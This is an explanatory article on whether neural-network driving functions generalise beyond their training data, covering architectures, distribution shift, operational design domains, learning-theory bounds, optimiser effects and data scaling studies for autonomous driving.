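# Whether a learned driving function generalises beyond its training scenarios

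## What does it mean for a learned driving function to generalise?

A learned driving function is software, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to examples of driving instead of writing as rules. It may detect other road users in a camera image, predict where they will go, choose a path for the car, or do all of these together. The examples come from recorded or simulated traffic, and however many there are, the car will meet situations that match none of them. The function generalises if it still produces the right output in those situations. In *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, Condurache defines generalisation as the ability to decide correctly on previously unseen data, and argues that most safety concerns about machine learning come back to it. Unseen data can range from a familiar junction with different cars on it to a light aircraft that has come down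 on the motorway.

### From sensor data to a driven path

Learned driving functions date back at least to 1989, when a research system called ALVINN learned to keep a test vehicle on the road. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) reports that ALVINN took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 points and one feedback value for the brightness of the road. It processed these inputs with 29 hidden units, and 46 output units indicated how sharply to turn. Current functions take in far more data, but engineers still build them into a car in one of two basic ways.

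A modular system splits the driving task among several modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual chain. A perception module turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with their classes, positions and speeds. A prediction module uses that list to estimate likely paths for each road user over the next several seconds. A planning module uses these paths to work out a trajectory for the car, which is a path with a time attached to each point, and a control module converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any module may be a neural network or hand-written code, so one car can contain several learned driving functions, each with its own training data and its own way of failing.

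An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained mapping. Its inputs are camera images, the car's speed and a route, sometimes with radar, laser ranging or a map, and its output is either steering and acceleration or a trajectory. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the term "end-to-end" is now used loosely. Many systems described this way still represent lanes and objects internally, but training adjusts all their parts together to improve the final plan. Part of the industry has moved towards this approach. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network in 2024.

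### Why engineers do not simply write the rules

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down. On a motorway, sharp braking may cause a rear-end collision, and hitting the ball may be the smaller risk. A team that writes rules must add "ball" to the objects that perception can report, then specify how strongly the car should avoid it in each context. The team must also handle roadworks, accidents ahead and other drivers' mistakes. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter.

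A hand-made list of object categories also limits a driving system. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) give the example of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, whom a system using such a list may misread. They worked for Wayve, a company that builds learned driving systems, so they had an interest in the conclusion, but the example is reasonable regardless of who gives it.

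Most developers of end-to-end systems therefore rely on imitation learning. They record human drivers' actions and the sensor data at each moment, then adjust the network's weights until its output for each recorded input is close to what the driver did. Some then add reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, often in simulation, and receives a higher numerical reward for better outcomes.

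The drawback is that nobody can tell how the function will behave by inspecting the network. ALVINN's layers were fully connected, which by Kapse's figures gives about 36,600 weights, none of which is a rule about kerbs or oncoming cars. Such a function is a black box in that people can observe its output for any input they try, but cannot translate its internal computation into reliable rules. In a modular system, an engineer can at least trace a bad manoeuvre back to, say, a missed detection. Tampuu and colleagues warn that when a function has few intermediate outputs, it may be difficult or even impossible to find out why it misbehaved. Modularity only helps locate the faulty module, though, and a learned perception module is itself a black box.

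### Training data, distribution and risk

Learning theory makes "generalises" measurable. Write *x* for an input, such as a second of sensor data, and *y* for the right output, such as the trajectory a good driver would follow. The training data are *m* such pairs. The theory assumes that they are independent draws from one distribution *D*, which fixes how probable each possible pair is. A loss function ℓ gives a number for how wrong an output is: zero for a correct one, more for a worse one. For a driving function *h* there are then two averages:

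training error = (1/*m*) × the sum of ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*) over the *m* training pairs

true risk = the expected value of ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*) for a new pair from *D*

Developers can compute the training error, but they want a low true risk, which Condurache calls generalisation error. A low training error doesn't guarantee this. A program that stored every training image with the driver's action and looked up the answer would have zero training error but no answer for a new image. Developers therefore hold back some recordings as test data and use them to estimate the true risk. Learning theory also supplies bounds on the true risk, which are valid as long as the assumption about how the data are drawn holds.

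That assumption is unreliable in driving. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 600 images of effectively one situation during a minute at a red light. If a developer splits those images randomly between training and test data, the test mostly measures memorisation, which is why Condurache lists the separation of the two datasets among the safety concerns. The distribution also changes over time as cities alter their road layouts and new vehicles appear. The function itself shifts the distribution too, because its steering determines what the camera will show next, whereas a human driver determined that in the recordings. Any such difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the situations in use is called a distribution shift. Hawke and colleagues even say that a learned driver faces a new distribution on every trip.

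### Where the function has to work, and how developers test it

Developers limit their claims about a car to a stated operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the engineering society SAE, defines this as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed. Standardland's *ODD* gives as examples access-controlled freeways with slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings, and a fixed geographical area in daylight only, at no more than 25 mph. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, the developer has to show that the car drives safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state.

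An operational design domain specifies the conditions in which engineers intend the car to drive, but not which scenarios they have recorded there. A scenario is a short stretch of traffic with its road, road users, weather and course of events, and is the unit used to describe driving inside the domain. A domain of "daylight, this district, up to 25 mph" excludes night and motorways, but the car could still meet a sofa in the lane.

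A developer can test a driving function on a scenario in two main ways. In an open-loop test, the function receives recorded inputs and the tester compares its output with the recording. A bad plan lowers the function's score but doesn't change the next input. In a closed-loop test, the function drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action affects what happens next. Many test designs fall between these two. *NuPlan* (2021), a planning benchmark, has one closed-loop task in which the other cars replay their recorded paths and another in which they react.

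Whether a driving function counts as generalising depends heavily on the test. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading end-to-end models only on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded moment, the plans of four models succeeded in 86 to 95 per cent of the turns under a strict rule. When the same models drove by themselves in three simulators reconstructed from real drives, they passed between 9 and 68 per cent of the turns under a more lenient rule. A replay of the recorded human drive passed 88 to 100 per cent. As far as the team could establish, flaws in the rendered images did not account for the failures. NAVSIM keeps its test recordings out of the training data, so the models' plans did generalise in the open-loop sense, but their driving in the simulators mostly did not.

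### New draws, new combinations, new elements

The situations that a training set lacks fall into three kinds, and the case for expecting correct behaviour is different for each.

A *new draw* is an unseen scenario from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the training data contain thousands of daytime left turns across oncoming traffic in one city. A left turn there tomorrow in daylight, with a different gap between the other cars, is a new draw. Held-out test data consist of new draws, and learning theory applies to them directly.

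In a *new combination*, every element occurs in the training data, but never all together. The recordings may contain children crossing the road by day and wet roads at night, but no child crossing a wet road at night. A *new element* is an object, layout or required behaviour that the data do not contain. Even an ordinary-looking scene can include one. If every recorded car stopped at every red light, a police officer waving traffic through a red light requires behaviour that is absent from the data and contradicts them.

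Good results on new draws are little evidence of good performance on new combinations, because true risk is an average weighted by frequency. If a combination makes up one scenario in 10,000 and the function fails in it every time, the overall failure rate rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A test set of 10,000 scenarios will contain that combination once on average, and may well not contain it at all. If the combination has no probability under *D*, no test set drawn from *D* will ever contain it. Success with new combinations also gives no assurance about new elements. A function may cope with a child on a wet road at night because it responds to the child and to the wet road much as it did when they appeared separately, but it has no earlier response to the officer's gesture to fall back on.

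The last two kinds are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. Hawke and colleagues use bicycles as their example of what a learned driver must cope with, since road bikes, cargo bikes and electric bikes share the cycle lane but differ a lot in looks and speed. The first cargo bike could count as a new element, or as a new combination of two wheels, a rider and a large box. Which it is depends on the vocabulary people choose for describing scenarios, and the network, being a black box, may group things differently.

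In Gao and colleagues' tests, a model's pass rate on one collection of junctions was a poor guide to its pass rate on another. Five of the models they tested, including their own, each had a "home" simulator on which its developers had trained it or reported results. These five passed an average of 64 per cent of the turns on their home simulators and 36 per cent on the other two. Some had never trained on their home scenes, so the advantage may partly come from developers keeping the version that scored best there.

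### Why the data are always limited

It would be hard to record every combination of driving conditions. Methods for building test scenarios often combine attributes of a scene, as in DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022), a report from the French transport ministry. If a method used just ten attributes (road type, junction layout, surface, weather, light, traffic density, kind of road user, that road user's manoeuvre, the car's own manoeuvre, what blocks the view) and each had five values, there would be 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations.

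Recording every combination once, at twenty seconds each, would take about 54,000 hours, which a large fleet can drive. But a fleet cannot choose which combinations it encounters. If three attributes each take some rare value in one scenario out of a hundred, independently of one another, the three rare values coincide once in a million scenarios, while common combinations recur thousands of times. The true figures will differ because some combinations are impossible and rare conditions often occur together, as snow and poor visibility do. Ten attributes also describe a scenario very coarsely. With fifteen, there are more than 30 billion combinations, and recording each for twenty seconds would take more than 19,000 years.

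None of this yet includes continuous quantities such as speed, distance and angle, and small differences in these can decide the outcome. On one of the simulators, Gao and colleagues started every turn from eight slightly different states, for instance half a metre to the side, three degrees off in heading or one metre per second faster. Most of the models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23 to 41 per cent of the turns. A table of ten attributes would put all eight drives in one cell, and a developer who had tried only one of them could have marked that cell as covered. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) accordingly treats the space of traffic situations as potentially infinite and as changing over time.

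Approval authorities nevertheless need an answer that covers more than the recordings. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles expect manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. Much of the evidence will come from recorded, simulated or driven scenarios. The safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, must therefore also justify claims about behaviour in situations that the data do not contain.

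## Why do neural networks generalise from limited data at all?

Countless functions can match every moment in a finite set of recordings and still differ elsewhere. Training picks one of them, and when the function is a deep neural network (one with many layers), it usually does well on new draws. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a low training error implies a low true risk, had an explanation for such success long before deep networks became common, but that explanation doesn't fit them. Researchers still disagree about what should replace it, or whether it needs replacing.

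### When a good fit is evidence

Suppose twenty recordings each show a driver reaching a junction and either stopping or carrying on. A function that decides by coin toss has a 1 in 2^20 chance, about one in a million, of matching all twenty decisions. If an engineer wrote down a single function before seeing the recordings and it matches all twenty, luck is a poor explanation. But if training searched through a billion coin-toss functions, about 950 would match by luck, so a match would not show that a function predicts better than chance.

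The same reasoning gives a formula. Count each error as 1 and each correct output as 0. For one function that somebody fixed in advance, the chance that its error rate on *n* independent examples understates its true risk by more than ε is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). If training chooses among *K* functions, the chance that at least one of them misleads by that much is at most *K* times as large. Setting the product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

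ε = √((ln *K* + ln 1/δ) / (2*n*))

With probability at least 1 − δ, no function in the set then has a true risk more than ε above its training error, including the one training selects. Because *K* enters only as a logarithm, a set a thousand times larger adds just 6.9 to the numerator.

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain how the theory extends this to infinite sets. A set has uniform convergence if, for a large enough sample, training error is probably close to true risk for all its functions at once, whatever the distribution. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that this holds exactly when the set has finite capacity, meaning limited flexibility in fitting arbitrary data. For yes-or-no decisions, the measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way.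 Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do this for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. The number of parameters does not measure capacity, since the curves sin(α*x*) have only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

The practical lesson was to choose a set of functions small enough for the training error to indicate how well the chosen function will drive in new scenarios, yet rich enough to include one that drives well. A model underfits when even the best function in the set drives badly. If the set is too rich, training picks up chance details of the recordings and the model overfits.

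### Networks that can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this explanation on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cars, ships and dogs. They trained standard networks on the true labels, then again after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights reached 100 per cent training accuracy both times. On the test images it scored 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. The random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

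The two runs used the same architecture, optimiser and images. Any bound that depends only on these must allow for the gap between training and test accuracy in the random-label run, which was about 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the run with true labels, where the gap was about 14 points, so it is far too loose to explain that result.

The random-label run, in which the network reached functions that memorise noise, counts against the idea that training can reach only a small part of what the weights can express. Regularisers, the usual additions to training that discourage overfitting, seem to explain only part of the generalisation. With random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, the same network scored 89.05 per cent on the test images, about three points more than without either. On ImageNet, which has some 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes,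 removing all regularisers lowered a larger network's test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent. That is a serious loss, but the accuracy is still far above the 0.1 per cent that guessing would give.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any outputs on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. Nine million weights would therefore be enough to reproduce the steering commands for four million camera frames of a million numbers each, even if someone had shuffled the commands. The theorem only establishes that suitable weights exist, but it shows that a large driving network has enough weights to memorise its recordings.

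### Past the point of perfect fit

A function interpolates its training data when its training error is zero. The classical intuition is that a set of functions rich enough to interpolate should overfit, and it often does when it is only just rich enough. But as the set grows further, the error on new data frequently falls again, a pattern called double descent.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reproduces it with ordinary curve fitting. The paper fits a sum of *p* polynomials of rising degree to *n* noisy measurements of a smooth function. While *p* is well below *n*, adding polynomials first lowers the error on new points and then raises it, as the curve starts to follow the noise. The error peaks when *p* equals *n*, because exactly one curve then passes through all the measurements, even if it has to swing wildly between them. Beyond the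 peak, infinitely many curves fit perfectly, and the error depends on which one the training method finds.

The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Its stochastic version uses a small batch of examples at each step. In curve fitting of this kind, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. High-degree polynomials need larger weights to have the same effect, so the low degrees account for most of the curve and the high degrees for the rest. Lavie and colleagues call the overfitting benign if the curve is right almost everywhere, tempered if noise causes visible but limited error, and catastrophic if the curve passes through every measurement but is wrong everywhere else, as happens at the peak.

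Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, writes the preference for simple curves directly into the training objective. He fits a polynomial *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + … + *w*ⱼ*x*ʲ of high order by minimising

misfit to the data + the sum of γʲ*w*ⱼ² over all terms *j*, with γ > 1

With γ = 2, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on *x* and 1,024 on *x*¹⁰. Suppose ten recorded drivers each kept a gap to the car in front proportional to their speed. Infinitely many polynomials of order 15 pass through all ten points, and some of them give a negative gap at speeds between those recorded. With speeds scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the penalised fit is very close to the straight line. If the data had a real bend, the fit could still use the higher terms, but with a larger penalty.

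Wilson compared this penalised polynomial with plain ones of orders 2 and 15 on three problems, each with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial performed as well as or better than the others throughout. In another example, a penalised polynomial of order 150 described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly. Zhang and colleagues had already observed both abilities in deep networks, and Wilson's example shows that the combination isn't unique to those networks.

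Engineers give a deep network only a weak penalty of this sort, or none, so the preference has to come from somewhere else. Wilson suggests that as a network gains weights, simple functions account for a growing share of the weight settings that fit the data. He cites evidence that larger networks, once trained, need less memory to store than smaller ones. He says it is still unclear why this happens.

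Deep networks also learn which inputs to treat as alike. In Wilson's example, a network estimates the angle at which a face is turned. Two photographs of faces at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, but the trained network can represent them by similar numbers in its inner layers. This ability presumably helps with driving too, where the same left turn looks very different at noon and at dusk. A function that treats the two as one situation needs fewer examples of each.

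### A guarantee for one trained network

The classical formula charges every function for the size of the whole set. Wilson's case rests on an older refinement, the countable hypothesis bound, in which each function has its own price. Rather than giving all *K* functions an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ, one hands out unequal shares before seeing the data, δ*P*(*h*) to function *h*. The same derivation then yields, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all functions at once,

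*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + Δ·√((ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ) / (2*n*))

- *R*(*h*) is the true risk of the function *h*, and *R̂*(*h*) its training error.
- Δ is the width of the range in which the loss can lie, which is 1 if a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0.
- *P*(*h*) is the weight that *h* received before anyone looked at the data. The weights of all functions add up to at most 1.
- δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.
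- *n* is the number of independent training examples.

A natural choice is to give high weight to functions with short descriptions. If a trained network compresses to a file of *C* bits, ln 1/*P*(*h*) is at most *C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C*. Developers can then train the network however they like, measure its training error and compressed file size, and use these to calculate the guarantee. The closely related PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a distribution over functions instead of a single one and can be tighter.

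A network that compresses to 100 kB, or 800,000 bits, has ln 1/*P*(*h*) of about 554,500. With four million training examples, treated as independent, and with δ = 0.05 and Δ = 1, dividing that figure by eight million and taking the square root gives a bound on the gap of about 0.26. A 100 kB network is small, since ALVINN's roughly 36,600 weights would fill 146 kB at four bytes each. Above a compressed size of about 1.4 MB, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

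For comparison, a function that engineers fixed before seeing the data, so that *P*(*h*) = 1, has a gap of about 0.0006, which comes from sampling error alone. If each example is a twenty-second scenario and the function handles all four million without error, the bound still allows one failure every nine hours of driving. For the 100 kB network, it allows one every 76 seconds. Both are useless as limits on a crash rate. For functions with no training errors, a similar argument gives a sharper limit on the true risk, (ln 1/*P*(*h*) + ln 1/δ)/*n*, which also holds for a function that training selected. It lowers the 100 kB network's limit from 0.26 to about 0.14, or one failure every 144 seconds. The fixed function's limit falls much further, to one failure in about 7,400 hours, but that figure doesn't apply to a network that was trained on those four million examples.

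Assuming that the frames are independent is also generous. At ten frames a second, four million frames are only 111 hours of driving. If each twenty seconds amounts to one independent example, *n* drops to 20,000. The gap for the fixed function then rises to about 0.009, and the gap for the 100 kB network rises to 3.7, which is no guarantee.

The method does better on easier problems. Wilson reports a bound by Lotfi and colleagues under which a network with millions of weights has an error of no more than 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, with at least 95 per cent probability. Zhang and colleagues measured an error of about 11 per cent for their best network on those images, so such a bound can come fairly close to actual performance. An error rate of one in six is still far too high for a driving developer to use, and it covers misclassified images rather than driving errors.

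### Does the old theory explain the success?

Wilson concludes that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation. VC dimension fails to explain why networks generalise because it depends on the whole set of functions, including the bad ones, whereas the countable hypothesis bound depends only on the function that training found. Zhang and colleagues had required any proposed explanation to distinguish a network trained on real labels from one trained on random labels.

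The bound passes that test. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. Anyone with the images and a network that reproduces the labels could recover all of it, so no such network can have a much shorter description. With *n* = 50,000, the formula turns those bits into a gap of about 1.07. The true gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for the memorising network. It can still give a meaningful guarantee for a network that fits true labels and compresses well.

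Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the newer explanations use "simple" in a different sense from the classical theorems. The classical theorems prove that the simplicity of a whole set of functions, meaning its low capacity, bears on generalisation. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training returns, such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to generalisation. The reason they give is that it depends on a choice of language, since a function with a short description in one code may have a long one in another. The classical guarantee also holds unchanged for a small set made up entirely of complicated functions.

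Wilson's bound attaches a guarantee to a single function, so it looks like a counterexample. They reply that the guarantee is tight only if the functions that fit the data also have high weight under *P*, which is an assumption about the problem. To check this with the numbers above, suppose an engineer picks an arbitrary, tangled function of 100 kB before seeing any data and gives it a weight of 1/2. If it then fits the four million examples, its gap is about 0.0007, almost as small as for the function with *P*(*h*) = 1. The small gap comes from the weight the engineer chose in advance, not from the function being simple.

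Wilson is right that the old mathematics is consistent with deep learning and can even certify that some networks generalise. A badly chosen *P* makes his bound loose but not invalid. The choice of language also matters less than the objection suggests, at least among ordinary programming languages, because translating a description from one to another adds at most the length of a translator program. But the bound can certify a compressible network only after training has produced one. It doesn't explain why a compressible function should fit the data, and on this point Sterkenburg and colleagues have the stronger argument. Wilson's answer is that real-world data, like trained networks, tend to have short descriptions, but this is the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing.

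This assumption may hold better for some tasks than for others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues in which the built-in preference of common networks suits image classification but not tabular data. They also describe an analysis that splits an interpolating function into a simple part, which makes the predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the remaining training points. Much of good driving is probably compressible, since keeping a distance and staying in lane are much the same everywhere. Rare situations are less promising, because a network could fit a manoeuvre that occurs only once in the recordings as a spike. Its training error would be zero, but the spike would be correct only at that one moment and would have no effect a street further on.

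### How much the optimiser contributes

If a preference for simple functions explains why neural networks generalise, that preference may come from gradient descent or from the architecture. Researchers separate the two with a thought experiment called guess and check, in which they draw all of a network's weights at random, check whether it fits the training data, and repeat until one does. If networks found this way generalise well, gradient descent speeds up the search but isn't needed for generalisation.

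Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analyse an idealised learner that uses a network *W* units wide and *D* layers deep. It picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the data to within a small tolerance. They assume that a much smaller network, *w* wide and *d* deep, would also account for the data.

Their proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. A network that is wrong on a share *t* of inputs fits *n* independent examples with probability at most (1 − *t*)ⁿ, so bad settings that fit the data become exponentially rare as *n* grows. Good settings stay plentiful because the small network fits inside the large one in many ways. One block of units copies the small network, and the biases hold all the other units at zero. The weights leading out of those other units can then take any value, because they only multiply zero. Madhow and Wang call this construction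 a deep lift. Once *n* is large enough, the good volume is much larger than the bad one, and the randomly chosen network is wrong on a new input with probability at most of the order of *wdWD*/*n*.

An optimiser with no preference can therefore generalise, at least in theory, but the result is hard to apply to networks of realistic size. For a small network 10 wide and 5 deep inside one 1,000 wide and 50 deep, the formula gives 0.6 with four million examples, before the constants and logarithms it omits. If *k* of the labels are wrong, the order rises to *W*(*wD* + *k*)*d*/*n*, which for the same network exceeds 1 if even one label in a hundred is wrong. This matters for imitation learning, where human drivers' actions serve as labels, because drivers make mistakes. Madhow and Wang name the unrealistic learning rule as the main limitation of their work.

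In other settings, networks do need gradient descent to generalise. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network that reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data, whereas gradient descent is known to generalise well. As the network gets deeper, guess and check improves and eventually generalises perfectly. The width theorem applies to units with an antisymmetric response, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Madhow and Wang's silent units require a response that is exactly zero for all negative inputs, which may be why the two results differ.

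Experiments have also disagreed, possibly because they used different amounts of data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, point out that one study that found guess and check inferior to gradient descent used at most 32 training images, while another with favourable results used far more. They studied the range in between, using 30, 300 and 600 training images of handwritten digits or clothing and networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient descent over guess and check generally shrank as the data grew. It is unknown whether this trend continues up to millions of driving scenes.

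The choice of training method still matters in practice. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained the same nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights of different sizes. With plain stochastic gradient descent in small steps, every version exceeded 99.5 per cent training accuracy, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this gap. Adam, a widely used method that adapts each weight's step size, reduced the gap to 4.3 percentage points. A well-tuned recipe with larger steps, a penalty on large weights and varied copies of the images removed it and reached 94.2 per cent test accuracy.

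Wilson's claim that networks can generalise respectably without the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions may well hold despite these findings, since even 58.6 per cent is far better than guessing. But a developer of driving systems needs more than that. Two networks with the same architecture, data and near-perfect training accuracy can differ by 26 points on new images, so evidence about one trained network doesn't automatically apply to a retrained version.

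### Why the guarantees stop at new draws

All the bounds above assume that the training examples and the future cases are independent draws from one distribution *D*. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, and leave it aside because the dispute isn't about it. Lavie and colleagues make it part of their definition of generalisation. The assumption is close to true for a benchmark made by splitting a single collection of photographs in two, but not for a car in use.

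Two functions can drive identically in every scenario that *D* can produce but differ when a police officer waves traffic through a red light, where one goes and the other stays put. Both have the same training error and the same true risk, and if their files are equally long, they get the same guarantee. A preference for short descriptions may even favour the wrong function, since leaving out a rule for police officers makes the description shorter.

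Suppose a share *q* of the scenarios in use are of kinds outside *D*, and the rest follow *D* exactly. The function might fail in all the unfamiliar scenarios, so the best available upper bound on its overall failure rate is (1 − *q*)*R*(*h*) + *q*. If *q* is one in a thousand and each scenario lasts twenty seconds, this bound allows a failure every five and a half hours even when the function is perfect on *D*. More recordings from *D* may lower *R*(*h*), at a rate that only driving experiments can establish, but they do not change *q*.

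## How much does more driving data help?

Learning theory gives an upper bound on a function's error, but for driving networks that bound is usually too high for developers to predict how much another thousand hours of recordings would help. Researchers can instead measure the gain by training the same kind of network on larger and larger datasets and testing every version on the same held-out recordings. In many areas of machine learning, the results follow a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Researchers have looked for such a law in driving in three large studies. In all three, the average prediction error kept falling as the data grew, but the results differ on how much the driving itself improves.

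### How fast the prediction error falls

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a paper they first posted in December 2024 and later revised, worked with about 4 million demonstrations by human drivers. These amount to some 30,000 hours and cover 23 types of scenario. Their network takes in camera images, laser ranging and two seconds of history, and plans the car's path for the next six seconds. They trained versions of it on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations and compared the plans with 1,300 test recordings. Their measure was the average displacement error, the mean distance between where the plan puts the car and where the human driver actually was at the same moment. The results fit

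*Y* = 0.6833 · *X*^(−0.188)

where *X* is the amount of training data and *Y* is the error on a normalised scale.

Unlike the factor 0.6833, the exponent does not depend on the units. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.188), or about 0.88, a cut of 12 per cent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.188) times the data, or about 40 times. Starting from 4 million demonstrations, that means 160 million, or 1.2 million hours of driving. A fleet of a thousand cars driving eight hours a day could record this in five months. Halving the error again would take the same fleet more than 16 years.

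The curve in Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, is less favourable still. They trained a camera-only network on ten datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours and tested it in regions where none of the training drives had taken place. They measured the error at the end of a three-second plan. Relative to the error at 16 hours, their fit is

*y* = 0.543 + 1.358 · *x*^(−0.396)

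with *x* in hours. The constant is a floor that remains however much data one adds. At 8,192 hours the second term is down to about 0.04, so even unlimited data could lower the error by only another 7 per cent or so. By their own calculation, an improvement of 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. Even these figures may be too low. When they fitted the curve only to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that in fact took 8,192.

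Part of that floor comes from the network, not the data. With an image encoder about twice as large, Naumann and colleagues reached the same accuracy with only about 3,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues' formula has no floor, but nobody knows whether it would hold at 160 million demonstrations.

A lower displacement error is also only a rough sign of better driving. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by a research organisation that develops driving systems, points out that a change of speed within the lane can raise the error more than swerving off the road does. For example, a plan that stays in its lane but is one metre per second slower than the human driver was is off by an average of three metres over six seconds. A plan that drifts steadily sideways over the same period and ends up three metres to the right, on the pavement, is off by an average of only 1.5 metres.

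### Whether the driving improves too

In closed-loop tests, Zheng and colleagues had the network drive through reconstructions of 100 recorded scenarios and scored its safety, comfort, rule-keeping, efficiency and navigation. Efficiency and navigation rose steadily with more data, and rule-keeping rose unevenly. Safety and comfort improved quickly at first, but the gains slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues suspect that once the plans are roughly right, small corrections seldom affect safety, and that a better mix of scenarios would then help more than a larger number of them. However, the closed-loop and open-loop tests used different sets of scenarios, which may explain some of the discrepancy between their results.

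Naumann and colleagues found that driving stopped improving much earlier. In their simulator, the distance the car covered before leaving the road increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre, although larger datasets continued to lower the prediction error.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result from Waymo, a company that develops driverless cars. They had about 500,000 hours of driving data and trained 84 networks with between 0.9 million and 118 million weights. The best way to use ten times as much computation was to make the network about 4.3 times as large and the dataset about 2.8 times as large. As computation grew in this way, the number of failures in closed-loop simulation fell along with the prediction error. They caution that their range of computation is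 too narrow to establish a power law, and their best-fitting curves also include a floor.

Waymo's researchers say their results conflict with earlier work because many earlier studies compared networks of different designs, whereas they changed only the scale. But Zheng and Naumann also kept their designs largely fixed and still saw the driving improve less than the predictions did, though their set-ups differ from Waymo's in other ways.

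| Study | What the function receives | Which plan it drives | What the study enlarged | Closed-loop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Camera images and laser ranging | The highest-scoring of several | Data | Reconstructed recordings, five weighted scores |
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | The only one it predicts | Data, with some tests of larger networks | Two motorway scenarios with little traffic, distance driven before leaving the road |
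| Baniodeh and colleagues | Positions and speeds of road users, road lines, traffic lights | A typical one of 128 samples | Data and network together | 30-second scenarios, number of failures |

Several of these differences favour the Waymo result. Waymo's function receives a description of the scene, so it cannot misread an image, while Naumann's network learned from real images and then drove on rendered ones. Altering the training images to reduce this difference did not end the plateau. Choosing a typical plan out of 128 also filters out the occasional odd one. Baniodeh and colleagues count a scenario as failed if the car causes a collision or travels much further, or much less far, than the human driver did. A function that predicts human driving more accurately will tend to do better by this standard, so the standard itself creates some of the agreement between the two kinds of test.

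Even with clean inputs, more data may not bring steady gains. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation function on object-level data, and its closed-loop results approached a plateau after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours. Naumann and colleagues attribute their own plateau partly to compounding errors, in which the function's small mistakes take the car into positions that the recordings do not contain. More recordings of good human driving add few examples of how to recover from these mistakes.

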